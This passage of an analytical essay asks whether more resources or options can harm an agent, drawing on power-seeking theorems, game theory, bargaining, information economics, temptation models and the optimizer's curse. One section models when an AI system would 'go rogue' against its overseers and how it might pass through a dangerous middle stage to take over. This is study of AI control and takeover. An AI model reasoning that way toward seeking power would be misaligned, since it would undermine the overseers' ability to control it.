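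A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows that in one toy environment at least three-quarters of the reshuffled reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately. If goals really are scattered in this way, these results strongly support a claim about "almost all goals", but they don't support the claim that more resources never hurt.

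Thorstad also objects more generally to counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland, so either the danger has an easy fix or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would want.

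Turner and colleagues also show that an agent may sensibly pass up a position with more power. In one environment, one route leads to a position from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads more directly to a position from which it can reach two of the same three. With random rewards, the powers of the two positions are ¾ and ⅔. The direct route is still optimal two times out of three, because the longer route is only a detour for an agent that prefers one of the two shared states. The detour is a drawback of getting the extra option, and doesn't affect whether having it could do harm.

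All of these results assume that planning takes no time or computation. The agent follows an *optimal policy*, a rule that already gives the best action in every state. Turner and colleagues note the odd consequence that anyone who plays the lottery counts as able to win it at will, because some policy picks the winning ticket.

One paper gives an example with an astronomical number of actions, which we can describe as a choice between a crossroads and a haystack. At the crossroads, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the haystack, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With random rewards, a perfect planner expects ⅔ from the crossroads and ¾ from the haystack. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can expect only ½ from the haystack and should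 prefer the crossroads. The paper defines a second measure of power for such agents, based on the best policy an agent knows about.

This is a step towards modelling bounded agents, but it shows only that options an agent can't find are worth little to it, not that they harm it. If we removed the two rare actions, the agent in the haystack would still expect ½. Those actions would be harmful only if the model penalized searching.

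Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, and said they had not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

### Is free power worth proving theorems about?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions the assumption that a larger menu is always worth having. Choosing from a larger menu takes more deliberation, and a person can rationally prefer a curated list. A person whose menu is larger than other people's may also face resentment and competition.

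Both points count against the claim that resources are never detrimental. Deliberation takes attention, and resentment is a side effect of holding resources. The models exclude both by assumption, so no theorem proved within them can refute Gallow's points. Deliberation may matter little for a machine that can compare a million options in a second, but the machine would still have to deal with resentful neighbours.

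Defining power as an ability with no downsides would avoid the problem, but Gallow dismissed this definition as close to a tautology. Birthday candles with no downsides are never a disadvantage either, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent AI will wave them around.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defends such idealisations partly by comparison with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Information is hardly ever free, but people still find the theorem useful.

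Tarsney is right that, in general, an idealised theorem can be worth having. Suppose a farmer expects to make £5,000 by planting now and £5,600 by waiting for a weather forecast, before paying for it. By Good's theorem, the second figure can't be lower than the first, so only its cost could make the forecast a bad buy. The farmer should pay up to £600 for it. The inclusion theorem separates the benefits of resources from their costs in the same way.

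But the comparison makes the theorem about resources look slightly better than it is. The farmer knows the price of the forecast before buying it, whereas the downsides of owning a large fortune depend on who notices and how they respond, which the theorem doesn't help us estimate. This favours Gallow's position, at least where the owner lives among others who can react.

Tarsney concedes that a real agent's options can rarely, if ever, be ranked by inclusion. This again favours Gallow if the aim is to predict behaviour, because we can't predict much from a theorem about choices that agents almost never face on its own.

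Tarsney expects the results to be more informative when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a real chance of getting such power might therefore accept large sacrifices and risks, unless it could already expect to do very well without it. In a world more like the present one, even the most powerful can't hope for anything like this, and seeking power rules out "a quiet, carefree, private life". Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little in such a world.

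This exception seems right. It also helps with side effects, since an agent that can get almost any outcome it wants has little to fear from others' resentment. But it doesn't address the burden of choosing. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility exactly and are certain that they always will.

Gallow accepts part of the idea that different goals lead to similar choices. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and an agent can take today's or wait for tomorrow's. If we know nothing about the agent's desires, the chance that today's prize is its favourite is one in five, so it will probably wait. Even an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

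However, having more choices later is not the same as having more resources, or even staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the agent has random desires and settles on a complete plan in advance, it is much more likely to start with roulette than with the safe option, because far more of the possible plans begin that way.

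## Games in which owning more makes a player worse off

The inclusion theorem compares an agent's options before and after it gains a resource, assuming that everyone else behaves the same. But people often change what they do when they learn what someone owns. Resentment, which Gallow mentioned, is one reason, though self-interest can be enough. A craftsman can be worse off for owning a useful machine if a customer who knows about it acts in her own interest.

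### The clock restorer's machine

Suppose a clock restorer, A, has a customer, B, who can order a full restoration (L) or a small repair (R). At first A can use only original parts (X). Then A inherits a machine that makes cheap copies (Y). Copies do no harm in a small repair but spoil a restoration, and B won't find out until months later. B orders without knowing which parts A will use, and A prepares the parts without knowing the order, so in effect they choose at the same time. The table gives A's payoff first.

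| | B orders a restoration (L) | B orders a small repair (R) |
|---|---|---|
| A uses original parts (X) | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses copies (Y) | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without the machine, only the first row applies. B gets 2 from a restoration and 1 from a small repair, so she orders the restoration and A gets 3. With the machine, copies are better for A whatever B orders, since A gets 4 instead of 3 from a restoration and 2 instead of 1 from a small repair. B can work this out, and a restoration would now get her 0, so she orders the small repair and A gets 2.

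Every outcome that was possible before is still possible, including a restoration with original parts, which both of them would prefer to what they get. A could promise not to use the machine, but if B believed the promise, A would gain by using it.

A can keep or scrap the machine for free and chooses perfectly, so the only condition that fails is the one about side effects. In the earlier notation, A's feasible set is F(r, b), where b is B's order. For either order, the machine raises A's best result by 1, but it also makes B change her order, which lowers A's best result by 2.

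We can see this more clearly by separating what A owns from what B believes. These are A's payoffs:

| | B thinks A has no machine | B thinks A has a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A has no machine | 3 | 1 |
| A has a machine | 4 | 2 |

Owning the machine raises A's payoff by 1 in either column, and being believed to own it lowers A's payoff by 2. A therefore does best with a machine that B doesn't know about, and worst with no machine when B believes there is one. If B thinks there is a probability q that A has the machine, a restoration is worth 2(1 − q) to her on average, so she orders the small repair whenever q is more than one half.

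If A and B were subagents voting on whether to accept the machine, both would vote no even though they want different things, because the machine lowers A's payoff from 3 to 2 and B's from 2 to 1.

### Schelling on giving up options

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that money, strength and skill in debate often hurt a bargainer, while the power to bind oneself helps. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled having this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself.

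The essay's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this value and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. A forfeit of $3,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still pay up to $17,000.

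The same reasoning shows that extra credit can hurt a buyer. Suppose the buyer has exactly $16,000 in savings and cannot borrow more, so the seller settles for that. If a bank then offers a loan of $3,000, the seller may hear of it and hold out for $19,000. The buyer ends up with the same house and a debt of $3,000. An inheritance of $3,000 would be safer, because at worst the seller gets all of it and the buyer still has the house and no debt.

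Schelling also noticed a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000. The third party would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so it does better to accept. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller couldn't afford to negotiate with them all.

In a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described commitments, threats and promises as versions of one move, in which a player "visibly and irreversibly" reduces some of their own payoffs. A, the clock restorer, could do this by signing a contract with a fine for using copies. A fine of more than 1 makes original parts the better choice whatever B orders, so B orders the restoration and A gets 3 without paying the fine. A fine of one half would leave A worse off than having no fine,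 because A would still use copies, B would still order the small repair, and A would get 1.5.

### Selling too much

Owning more can also hurt a trader in a market, where prices depend on how much people bring to sell. Unlike the restorer's customer, who reacts to what A might do, nobody in the market has to suspect anyone else. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) showed that a trader can gain by throwing goods away before the market opens.

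Suppose a grower has 20 crates of apples and a baker has 10 crates of bread. Each wants a mixture of the two, and scores x crates of apples and y crates of bread at

u(x, y) = −1/x² − 1/y².

For small trades, someone with these tastes who holds x crates of apples and y crates of bread would give up bread for apples at a rate of (y/x)³ crates of bread per crate of apples. In a competitive market, both traders end up with two crates of apples for every crate of bread, the same ratio as the total supply. A crate of apples therefore trades for (½)³, or one eighth, of a crate of bread. The grower sells 16 crates of apples for 2 of bread, and ends up with 4 crates of apples and 2 of bread.

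If the grower first destroys 10 crates of apples, the supplies are equal and a crate of apples trades for a crate of bread. The grower sells 5 and ends up with 5 crates of each, which is more of both goods than before. Half as many apples are worth four times as much bread, because their price is eight times higher. The baker is worse off, with 5 crates of each instead of 16 of apples and 8 of bread.

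Hiding the apples works even better than destroying them. If the grower leaves 10 crates in a barn until trading is over, they end up with 15 crates of apples and 5 of bread. According to Yi's *Manipulation via Withholding* (1991), Postlewaite proved in 1979 that hiding goods can benefit their owner in competitive markets and under any other allocation rule that exhausts the possible mutual gains and leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept their own goods. Yi showed that the second requirement is unnecessary, and that hiding can still help even if people recover only part of what they hide.

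A grower who understands this isn't harmed by owning 20 crates, because they can destroy or hide half of them. The harm comes from taking the price as given, though doing so is sensible for one grower among thousands. If such a grower destroyed 10 crates, the price would hardly change, and they would end up with about 2 crates of apples and 1 of bread.

Suppose there are thousands of growers and as many bakers, and a good harvest doubles every grower's crop from 10 crates to 20. Each grower goes from 5 crates of each good to 4 of apples and 2 of bread, and no grower would gain by destroying part of their own crop alone. They would all vote for a rule that made everyone destroy half their crop. Each would then gain by breaking the rule, since a grower who kept all 20 crates could trade at the higher apple price and end up with 10 of each good. Monotonicity still holds for each grower's own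 apples, because the loss comes from the other growers' larger crops. A windfall that would benefit any one member can therefore hurt them all if everyone receives it.

Discarding goods may help one trader without helping the pair. Manea and Maskin (2023), in *Withholding and damage in Bayesian trade mechanisms*, studied trade between one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. They found that the designer of the trading rules can never increase welfare by burning money or withholding the good from both traders, but can sometimes increase it by damaging the good for the seller.

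### News that spoils insurance

Good proved that free information never harms a lone expected-utility maximiser on average. Tarsney compared this theorem with the one about resources. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let a stand for an action and e for the evidence. Good's result is that

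E[maxₐ E(u(a) | e)] ≥ maxₐ E(u(a)).

The right-hand side is what the agent expects from the best action it can choose without the evidence. The left-hand side is what it expects if it sees the evidence first and then chooses the best action given what it saw. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the evidence.

The proof assumes that looking doesn't change anything else that affects the result. This is reasonable for a hiker who checks the weather, because reading the forecast doesn't affect the rain, but it is less reasonable for someone who wants to buy insurance.

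*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) shows that news can be valuable to a trader who learns it secretly even when it is worthless to traders as a group. In its example, each trader will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade promises of corn that apply only in good conditions or only in bad ones. A trader who secretly learns that conditions will be good can sell promises of all 80 units of bad-year corn, which will never have to be delivered, and use the money to buy another 133 units of good-year corn. If everyone learns the news at once, nobody will buy bad-year corn, and all the traders end up with the 200 units they would have had anyway.

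News can also make everyone worse off. Suppose a current brings fish to one of two islands each year, with equal chances. The lucky island catches 49 tonnes and the other catches 1. Each island's score is the square root of the tonnes it ends up with, so it dislikes risk. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 25 tonnes for certain and scores 5. If a scientist publishes a perfect forecast before they sign, the island that expects 49 tonnes refuses to share. Each island then scores 7 in half the years and 1 in the others, an average of 4.

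Each island would give up as much as 9 of its 25 tonnes to stop the scientist from publishing, since 16 tonnes for certain also scores 4. Hirshleifer concluded that traders who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. If the islands sign before the forecast is published, it does no harm. The forecast could also increase the catch, for instance by telling the fleets where to go, and Hirshleifer noted that such gains in production could offset the lost insurance. In this example, they would have to raise both the good and the bad catch by about 56% to do so.

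*The Two Faces of Information* (2021) combines two effects of public information in a single model of an economy. The information helps people protect themselves against shocks, but it also makes it harder for them to share risks with one another. Where sharing is the better protection, even free and precise public information is undesirable.

An island can't escape the harm by declining to read the forecast, because the other island may have read it. Suppose only the eastern island can see the forecast. If it looks in secret, it can sign in its bad years and refuse in its good ones, for an average score of 6. If the western island knows that the eastern island has looked, it will realise that the eastern island offers to share only when the current is heading west, so it will refuse and both will average 4. As with the restorer's machine, a resource that would help its owner in secret hurts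 when others know about it.

Information is also hard to discard because, as Schelling observed, nobody can convincingly commit to forgetting something. This is one reason people use intermediaries. For example, companies will give trade secrets to a statistical bureau if the bureau is required to destroy the individual figures after publishing the averages.

### Disposal that others can see

A defender of the original claim can reasonably reply to the clock example that the restorer should smash the machine in front of the customer before she orders.

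This works quite generally. Suppose an agent with resources r′ can go back to r at no cost, publicly and irreversibly, before anyone else acts, and the others don't care that it once had more. If it goes back, they face the same game as if it had owned r all along. If that game has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of choices from which no player would want to deviate alone, the agent can get its old payoff by going back, or keep the extra resources if that would be better. The argument is the same as for the inclusion theorem, except that the agent chooses between whole games.

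The restorer shows what happens when one of these requirements fails. Scrapping the machine is free in every row.

| What A does | What B orders | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the machine | Small repair | 2 |
| Scraps it in front of B before she orders | Restoration | 3 |
| Scraps it in secret | Small repair | 1 |
| Scraps it after B has ordered | Small repair | 1 |
| Scraps it in front of B, but can rent another for 0.5 | Small repair | 1.5 |

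In the last three rows, A does worse than if it had kept the machine, because it has lost the use of the machine without changing B's choice. Free disposal in the economists' sense is therefore not enough. B must also see the disposal in time, and replacing the machine must cost more than the 1 that A would gain by using it.

It may be hard to provide such evidence. Schelling pointed out that one can send a signed cheque by post but can't prove over the telephone that a cheque is signed. He also mentioned the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a country may want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing a surprise attack.

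Being able to prove what one has given up can be dangerous. If voters could prove how they had voted, they could sell their votes, but anyone could also threaten them into voting a certain way. Schelling therefore stressed that the secret ballot has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, a blackmailer could demand that they do so. Open disposal protects an owner only if nobody can make such a demand first.

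### When an AI system would gain from more power

In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI system would have reason to "go rogue", or seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He argues that the system would compare its best attempt to gain power with its best alternative, so showing that power would be useful isn't enough. The comparison would depend on the system's chance of success, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

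We can write this as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance of success, w the value of succeeding after subtracting the system's dislike of the means, l the value of failing, and n the value of its best alternative. An expected-utility maximiser will make the attempt if

pw + (1 − p)l > n.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with a roughly even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she'll have to go on the run. Suppose she scores success at 80, failure at 0 and her present job at 50. The theft is then worth 40 on average, so she shouldn't attempt it unless her chance of success is above 62.5%.

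Most of these considerations concern getting power, so they don't bear on whether having it can hurt. But overseers may also react to what a system could do, before it does anything. Suppose an AI system has the same scores as the employee. With little computing power, it has a 10% chance of succeeding if it goes rogue. The attempt would be worth 8 and its work is worth 50, so the system carries on working and its overseers leave it alone.

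With more computing power, its chance of success would be 70% if nobody intervened. The attempt would then be worth 56, so the system would make it. If the overseers foresee this, they may restrict the system first. Suppose their restrictions reduce its chance of success to 10% again and the value of its ordinary work to 30. The system still doesn't go rogue, but like the restorer, it is worse off because of something it could have done, in this case by 20 compared with having less computing power.

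With enough computing power, the overseers' response might no longer matter. If the system had a 95% chance of success whatever they did, the attempt would be worth 76. So as its resources grow, its result falls from 50 to 30 and then rises to 76. Carlsmith makes a related point about "easy" power-seeking. If a system is almost certain to succeed, it can largely ignore how bad failure would be, and if it has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that it doesn't mind using. Even a slight use for the power may then make the attempt worthwhile.

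To reach that position, a system may have to pass through the dangerous middle. Schelling described the same problem for a country about to acquire an unbeatable weapon for surprise attacks. Its enemy may strike before the country has the weapon, so the country may do better to renounce it, if it can find a convincing way to do so.

How much these games matter for AI depends on whether a system can become powerful enough to take over without first passing through a stage in which others could still stop it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast, the first superintelligent system could take over the world. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because many slightly weaker systems would already exist, and some might be helping to guard it. A system in that position would have reason to care how others responded to its resources.

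The system in the example might even prefer to have less computing power, since it would gain by giving up the extra if its overseers then lifted their restrictions. But deleting one program doesn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere, so the overseers might not believe that the system had given up the extra power. They could instead limit the computing power themselves, which is a case of what Carlsmith calls "option control", or shaping what an AI system is able to do. If they could verify that the limit held, they could safely let the system return to the work it valued at 50.

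## Theories of choice in which unwanted options cannot be ignored

In those games, extra resources did harm because other people reacted to them. Extra options can also hurt an agent when nobody else is involved, as they do the dieter with the full fridge. Economists study this by asking how an agent would rank *menus*, which are sets of options it will choose from later. Someone who books a restaurant in the morning is choosing a menu for lunch. A feasible set is also a menu, so the claim that more resources never hurt means that adding items never makes a menu worse.

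Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, took as an axiom that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. An agent that already knows its tastes satisfies the axiom trivially, since it values each menu only by its best item. The axiom is more interesting for an agent that is unsure what it will want. Suppose a diner is equally likely to crave fish or steak this evening, and will score the dish she craves at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her now, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 10.

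If p(s) is the probability that her tastes turn out to be s, she values a menu A at

V(A) = Σ p(s) × [the highest u(x, s) among the items x in A],

where the sum is over all the tastes she might have. Adding an item to A can't lower any of these maxima, so V(A) can't fall. This is the inclusion theorem applied once for each possible taste. It assumes that the dishes she doesn't order have no effect on her, and that she can find her favourite without effort or mistakes.

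### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger by midday. They give each item two scores. The first, u, is what the item is worth to her if it is the only thing on the menu, and the second, v, is how strongly it tempts her. She values a menu A at

U(A) = max (u + v) − max v,

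where both maxima are over the items in A. At lunch she picks the item with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between her plan and her craving. If this isn't the most tempting item on the menu, she also pays a cost of self-control, equal to the difference between the two items' v.

Suppose a salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 2.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
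|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Burger only | Burger | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 4 − 2 = 2 |

She eats the salad whether or not there is a burger, so nobody could tell from her lunches that the burger harmed her. But resisting it lowers the menu's value to her by 2. A more tempting burger would lower it further, up to a v of 3. Above that, she would give in and the menu would be worth 1, as if there were no salad.

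Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's axiom with *set betweenness*. If one menu is at least as good as another, then the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. Neither axiom implies the other. The diner who may crave fish or steak satisfies Kreps's axiom but violates set betweenness, because she values a restaurant that serves both more than one that serves only fish or only steak. The diner who resists the burger satisfies set betweenness but violates Kreps's axiom. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model only the most tempting item matters, so adding a pie with v = 2 to the salad and the burger would do no further harm. They acknowledge that temptations might add up or arise at random, but exclude these cases to stay close to the standard theory. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that set betweenness is too restrictive. It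 seems wrong, for example, for a dieter who finds ten cakes harder to resist than one.

An older approach, which Gul and Pesendorfer trace to Strotz (1955), treats the diner in the morning and the diner at lunch as two selves with different preferences. Removing the burger then pleases one self and frustrates the other, so we can't say the diner is better off. If the two selves were subagents under a unanimity rule, they would neither add the burger to the menu nor remove it. Gul and Pesendorfer's model instead has a single agent whose preferences don't change, and she is clearly better off without the burger.

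A defender of the original claim can reply that she should book a vegetarian restaurant in the morning. More generally, suppose an agent can cut any menu down for free before it faces the temptation. It can then get

U*(A) = the highest U(B) among all the menus B contained in A.

U* never falls when A grows, because every subset of the old menu is also a subset of the new one. Free disposal therefore restores monotonicity, provided that the agent discards the temptation before lunchtime, because by then she is already using self-control to resist it.

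But the diner may later need what she gave up. Suppose that on some days she comes back from a long walk, and the burger then has u = 8 instead of 1. With both dishes on the menu, she would eat the burger on those days and get 8, and on other days she would get 2. If one day in four is a walking day, she would average 3.5, so she should book the vegetarian restaurant, which gives her 4 every day. An untempted diner would average 5 from the full menu, so booking ahead protects the tempted diner from harm but doesn't let her benefit from the burger.

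A more capable agent might not do much better. It might be good at foreseeing temptation and finding ways to commit itself, but neither ability makes the burger less tempting. Halving v for the burger would reduce the utility lost by resisting it from 2 to 1, and only v = 0 would eliminate the loss. Choosing what to exclude can also be hard, since ten dishes can form 1,023 different menus.

### Options that look better in hindsight

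Rejected options can also count against an agent later. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, give the example of a physician who reads a diagnostic report, picks a treatment and then learns which type of patient she had. Someone may then ask why she didn't pick the treatment that turned out to be best. She loses K points, through blame or regret, for every point by which her choice fell short of it.

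The two types of patient are equally common, and the report identifies the type correctly 60% of the time.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

With only the first two treatments, the physician's patients score 6 on average, and they would score 8 if she could choose with perfect hindsight. The menu is worth 6 − 2K to her. Adding the experimental treatment raises the actual average to 6.5 and the average with hindsight to 10, so the menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is more than one third, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available.

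She can't avoid the blame by ignoring the experimental treatment, because ignoring it is what she would be blamed for. She has to exclude it beforehand, and her patients then lose half a point on average. If an outside body blames her, the blame is a side effect of holding the option, and it disappears if the body doesn't know she had it. Cheung and Wang note that a manager who faces such scrutiny may explore widely but keep rejected experiments off the record.

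The physician has less reason to exclude the treatment when the report is more accurate. If the report were right 80% of the time, she would exclude the treatment only if K were above 5/3. With a perfect report she would never exclude it, because she would always make the choice that is best in hindsight.

### The cost of thinking

If thinking about a menu takes effort, it seems obvious that a long menu could be worse than a short one. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, showed that effort alone isn't enough. Their agent is unsure of its tastes and can learn about them by thinking. Let G be a way of thinking and c(G) its cost. The agent values a menu A at

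V(A) = max over G of { E[max over x in A of E(u(x) | G)] − c(G) }.

The agent decides how to think, puts in the effort that takes, and chooses the item that then looks best. If someone adds items to the menu, the agent can still think the same way with the same effort, and the best item can't look any worse. So V(A) doesn't fall, and Ergin and Sarver keep Kreps's axiom.

They give up the *independence* axiom, under which an agent that prefers menu A to menu B also prefers a mixture of A with any third menu to the same mixture of B with that menu. In their example, a coin toss will send a diner to either a seafood restaurant or a steakhouse, each with two dishes. At each restaurant, she would score one dish at 10 and the other at 4, but the effort of working out which is which lowers her score by 2 per restaurant. If she knows where she is going, she can think and get 10 − 2 = 8, which beats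 the 7 she would get on average by guessing.

If she has to order for both restaurants before the toss, she guesses and gets 7, because thinking about both would get her 6 and thinking about one would get her 6.5. An equal mixture of the restaurants is therefore worth 7 to her, although each alone is worth 8 and independence would make the mixture worth 8 too. She dislikes planning for a restaurant she may not visit, but she would never object to a restaurant adding a dish.

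The same is true of an agent with limited time rather than costly effort, which Ergin and Sarver show is a special case of their model. De Oliveira and Mensch (2025), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, likewise study an agent that chooses how much costly information to acquire about the world. They observe that for this agent "flexibility is never harmful".

*The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2008 working paper, published 2013) reaches the opposite result by making the thinking cost depend on the menu. The agent values a menu A at what it expects to get from the items, minus a thinking cost C(A), which it can't reduce by deciding to think less. In Ortoleva's example, a customer chooses between three phone companies that offer 3, 6 and 40 plans, and each longer list includes the shorter ones. Suppose the best plan for her at each company is worth 20, 26 and 30 on average,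 and the thinking cost rises by a fixed amount for every plan after the first.

| Company | Plans | Expected value of best plan | Net value if each extra plan costs 0.5 | Net value if each extra plan costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20 | 19 | 19.8 |
| B | 6 | 26 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10.5 | 26.1 |

At 0.5 per plan she prefers B to both the shorter list and the longer one, so her overall ranking violates Kreps's axiom. Ortoleva applies the axiom only to her "genuine" preference, which is how she would rank the menus if thinking took no effort.

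To identify the genuine preference, Ortoleva imagines that the customer picks one plan from each of two companies, and a lottery then decides which one she gets. She has to think about both lists whether the odds are 50–50 or 51–49. So if she wants the odds to shift slightly towards company C, she must expect a better plan from C, however much effort the thinking takes. Ortoleva also allows that an extra item can make thinking easier. Adding ten million dollars to a wine list, for example, would settle the choice at once.

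Ergin and Sarver disagree with Ortoleva about how much control an agent has over its own thinking. Ergin and Sarver's diner thinks exactly as much as is worthwhile, while Ortoleva's customer expects to think too much, which Ortoleva compares to giving in to temptation. Experiments on choice overload are evidence about which description fits people better. But Ergin and Sarver's reply to the claim that long menus do harm is sound for any agent that can stop thinking when more thought isn't worthwhile.

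Their argument also assumes that reading the menu takes no effort. The phone customer may have to read all 40 plans to find out which 34 to ignore, and if she reads none of them, she can't buy a plan. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) models buyers in this position, who must either make the effort to inspect a whole menu or leave without buying.

Suppose each extra plan lowers the customer's payoff by 1. Company C's list is then worth 30 − 39 = −9 to her, so she refuses to look at it and gets 0. This avoids the loss, but she would have got 21 from company B's list. If she could find B's six plans at the top of C's list and stop there, she would get 21 from C as well. So declining to look restores monotonicity only if it lets her get back to the old menu, which refusing the whole list does not.

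Deciding when to stop thinking also takes thought. Ergin and Sarver discuss this as a problem of infinite regress. If we count the effort an agent puts into solving a problem, the agent faces the harder problem of how much effort to put in, and the effort of solving that should count too. They answer that an agent whose choices satisfy their axioms behaves *as if* it had found the best way to think. This is a reasonable way to describe behaviour, but it doesn't explain how a real agent could find the best way to think.

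Faster thinking makes the failure smaller. At a thinking cost of 0.1 per plan, the customer prefers C's 40 plans, as the last column of the table shows. But if C sold a single basic plan with ten optional features, she would have 1,024 versions to compare, at a total thinking cost of 102.3. An agent with precise goals might not need to work out what it wants, which Ortoleva calls introspection, so its only thinking cost would come from search. The failure disappears entirely only if the thinking cost is zero or the agent can stop thinking.

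### Estimates that are too high

An agent can choose badly because it misjudges its options, even if thinking takes it no time or effort and it has no cravings. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an agent that estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than the agent estimated, even if its estimates are unbiased, because overestimating an option makes the agent more likely to pick it.

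Suppose an agent knows that one option is worth 1. We add n options worth 0, but the agent sees only an estimate of each, with an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate stays below 1 with probability 0.84, so the agent picks the good option with probability 0.84ⁿ, which is also the average value of its choice. That average is 1 with no added options, 0.84 with one, and about 0.18 with ten. With ten, the agent's estimate of the option it picks averages about 1.6.

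An agent can be disappointed by its choice without being harmed by it. If it picks among three options of equal value, with errors of the same size as before, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, but the agent loses nothing because the other two were no better. When the values differ, a wrong choice matters more but is also less likely. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), an agent choosing among three options at a spacing of 1 picks the best one 73% of the time, and its average disappointment is 0.54. At a spacing of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. Because of a simulation error, the original article reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a spacing of 1.

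In the example with n added options, the agent does worse because it treats a noisy estimate as being as reliable as a known value. It can correct for this by combining each noisy estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what such options are usually worth. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same spread as the errors. By Bayes' rule, the agent should then halve each estimate. An estimate of 1.6 becomes 0.8, so the agent now prefers the option known to be worth 1.

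If this prior is correct, more options help. The agent expects about 1.03 with one added option and 1.21 with ten, and Good's theorem about free information implies that this expectation can never fall below 1. If all ten added options are worth 0, the prior is too optimistic, but the agent still gets 0.79 instead of 0.18.

An agent that knew the average size of its disappointment could subtract it from the winning estimate and report an accurate figure, but it would still have picked the same option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related point about choosing between treatments after a randomised experiment: the best correction depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

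Discounting makes good options less appealing as well as bad ones. With the prior above, the agent turns down unfamiliar options with an estimate of 1.9, including the few that are worth 3, though this is still the right policy on average.

More accurate estimates are a less reliable remedy than discounting. The table shows what an agent that doesn't discount can expect when it adds options worth 0 to the option worth 1.

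| Standard deviation of the errors | 1 added option | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ½ | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| ¼ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

If the errors are normally distributed, enough bad options will bring the agent's expected result close to zero, however accurate its estimates are. An agent can use more computing power both to estimate values more accurately and to generate more candidates, as AI models do when they produce many answers and select one. If the number of candidates grows fast enough, a more capable agent may do worse than a less capable one. An agent that discounts its estimates correctly doesn't have this problem, even if those estimates are crude.

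The difficulty is finding the right prior. Suppose the agent with ten bad options believes that the values of such options have a standard deviation of 3. It will reduce its estimates by only a tenth and get 0.24, hardly better than if it hadn't discounted at all. However, it may be able to learn the prior from the estimates by using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, and that a similar paper did so a year later.

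If the agent knows that its errors have a standard deviation of 1, and its estimates vary by about that much, it can infer that the options hardly differ in value. This inference is rough with ten estimates but much more reliable with a thousand.

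## When subagents with different goals still agree to acquire

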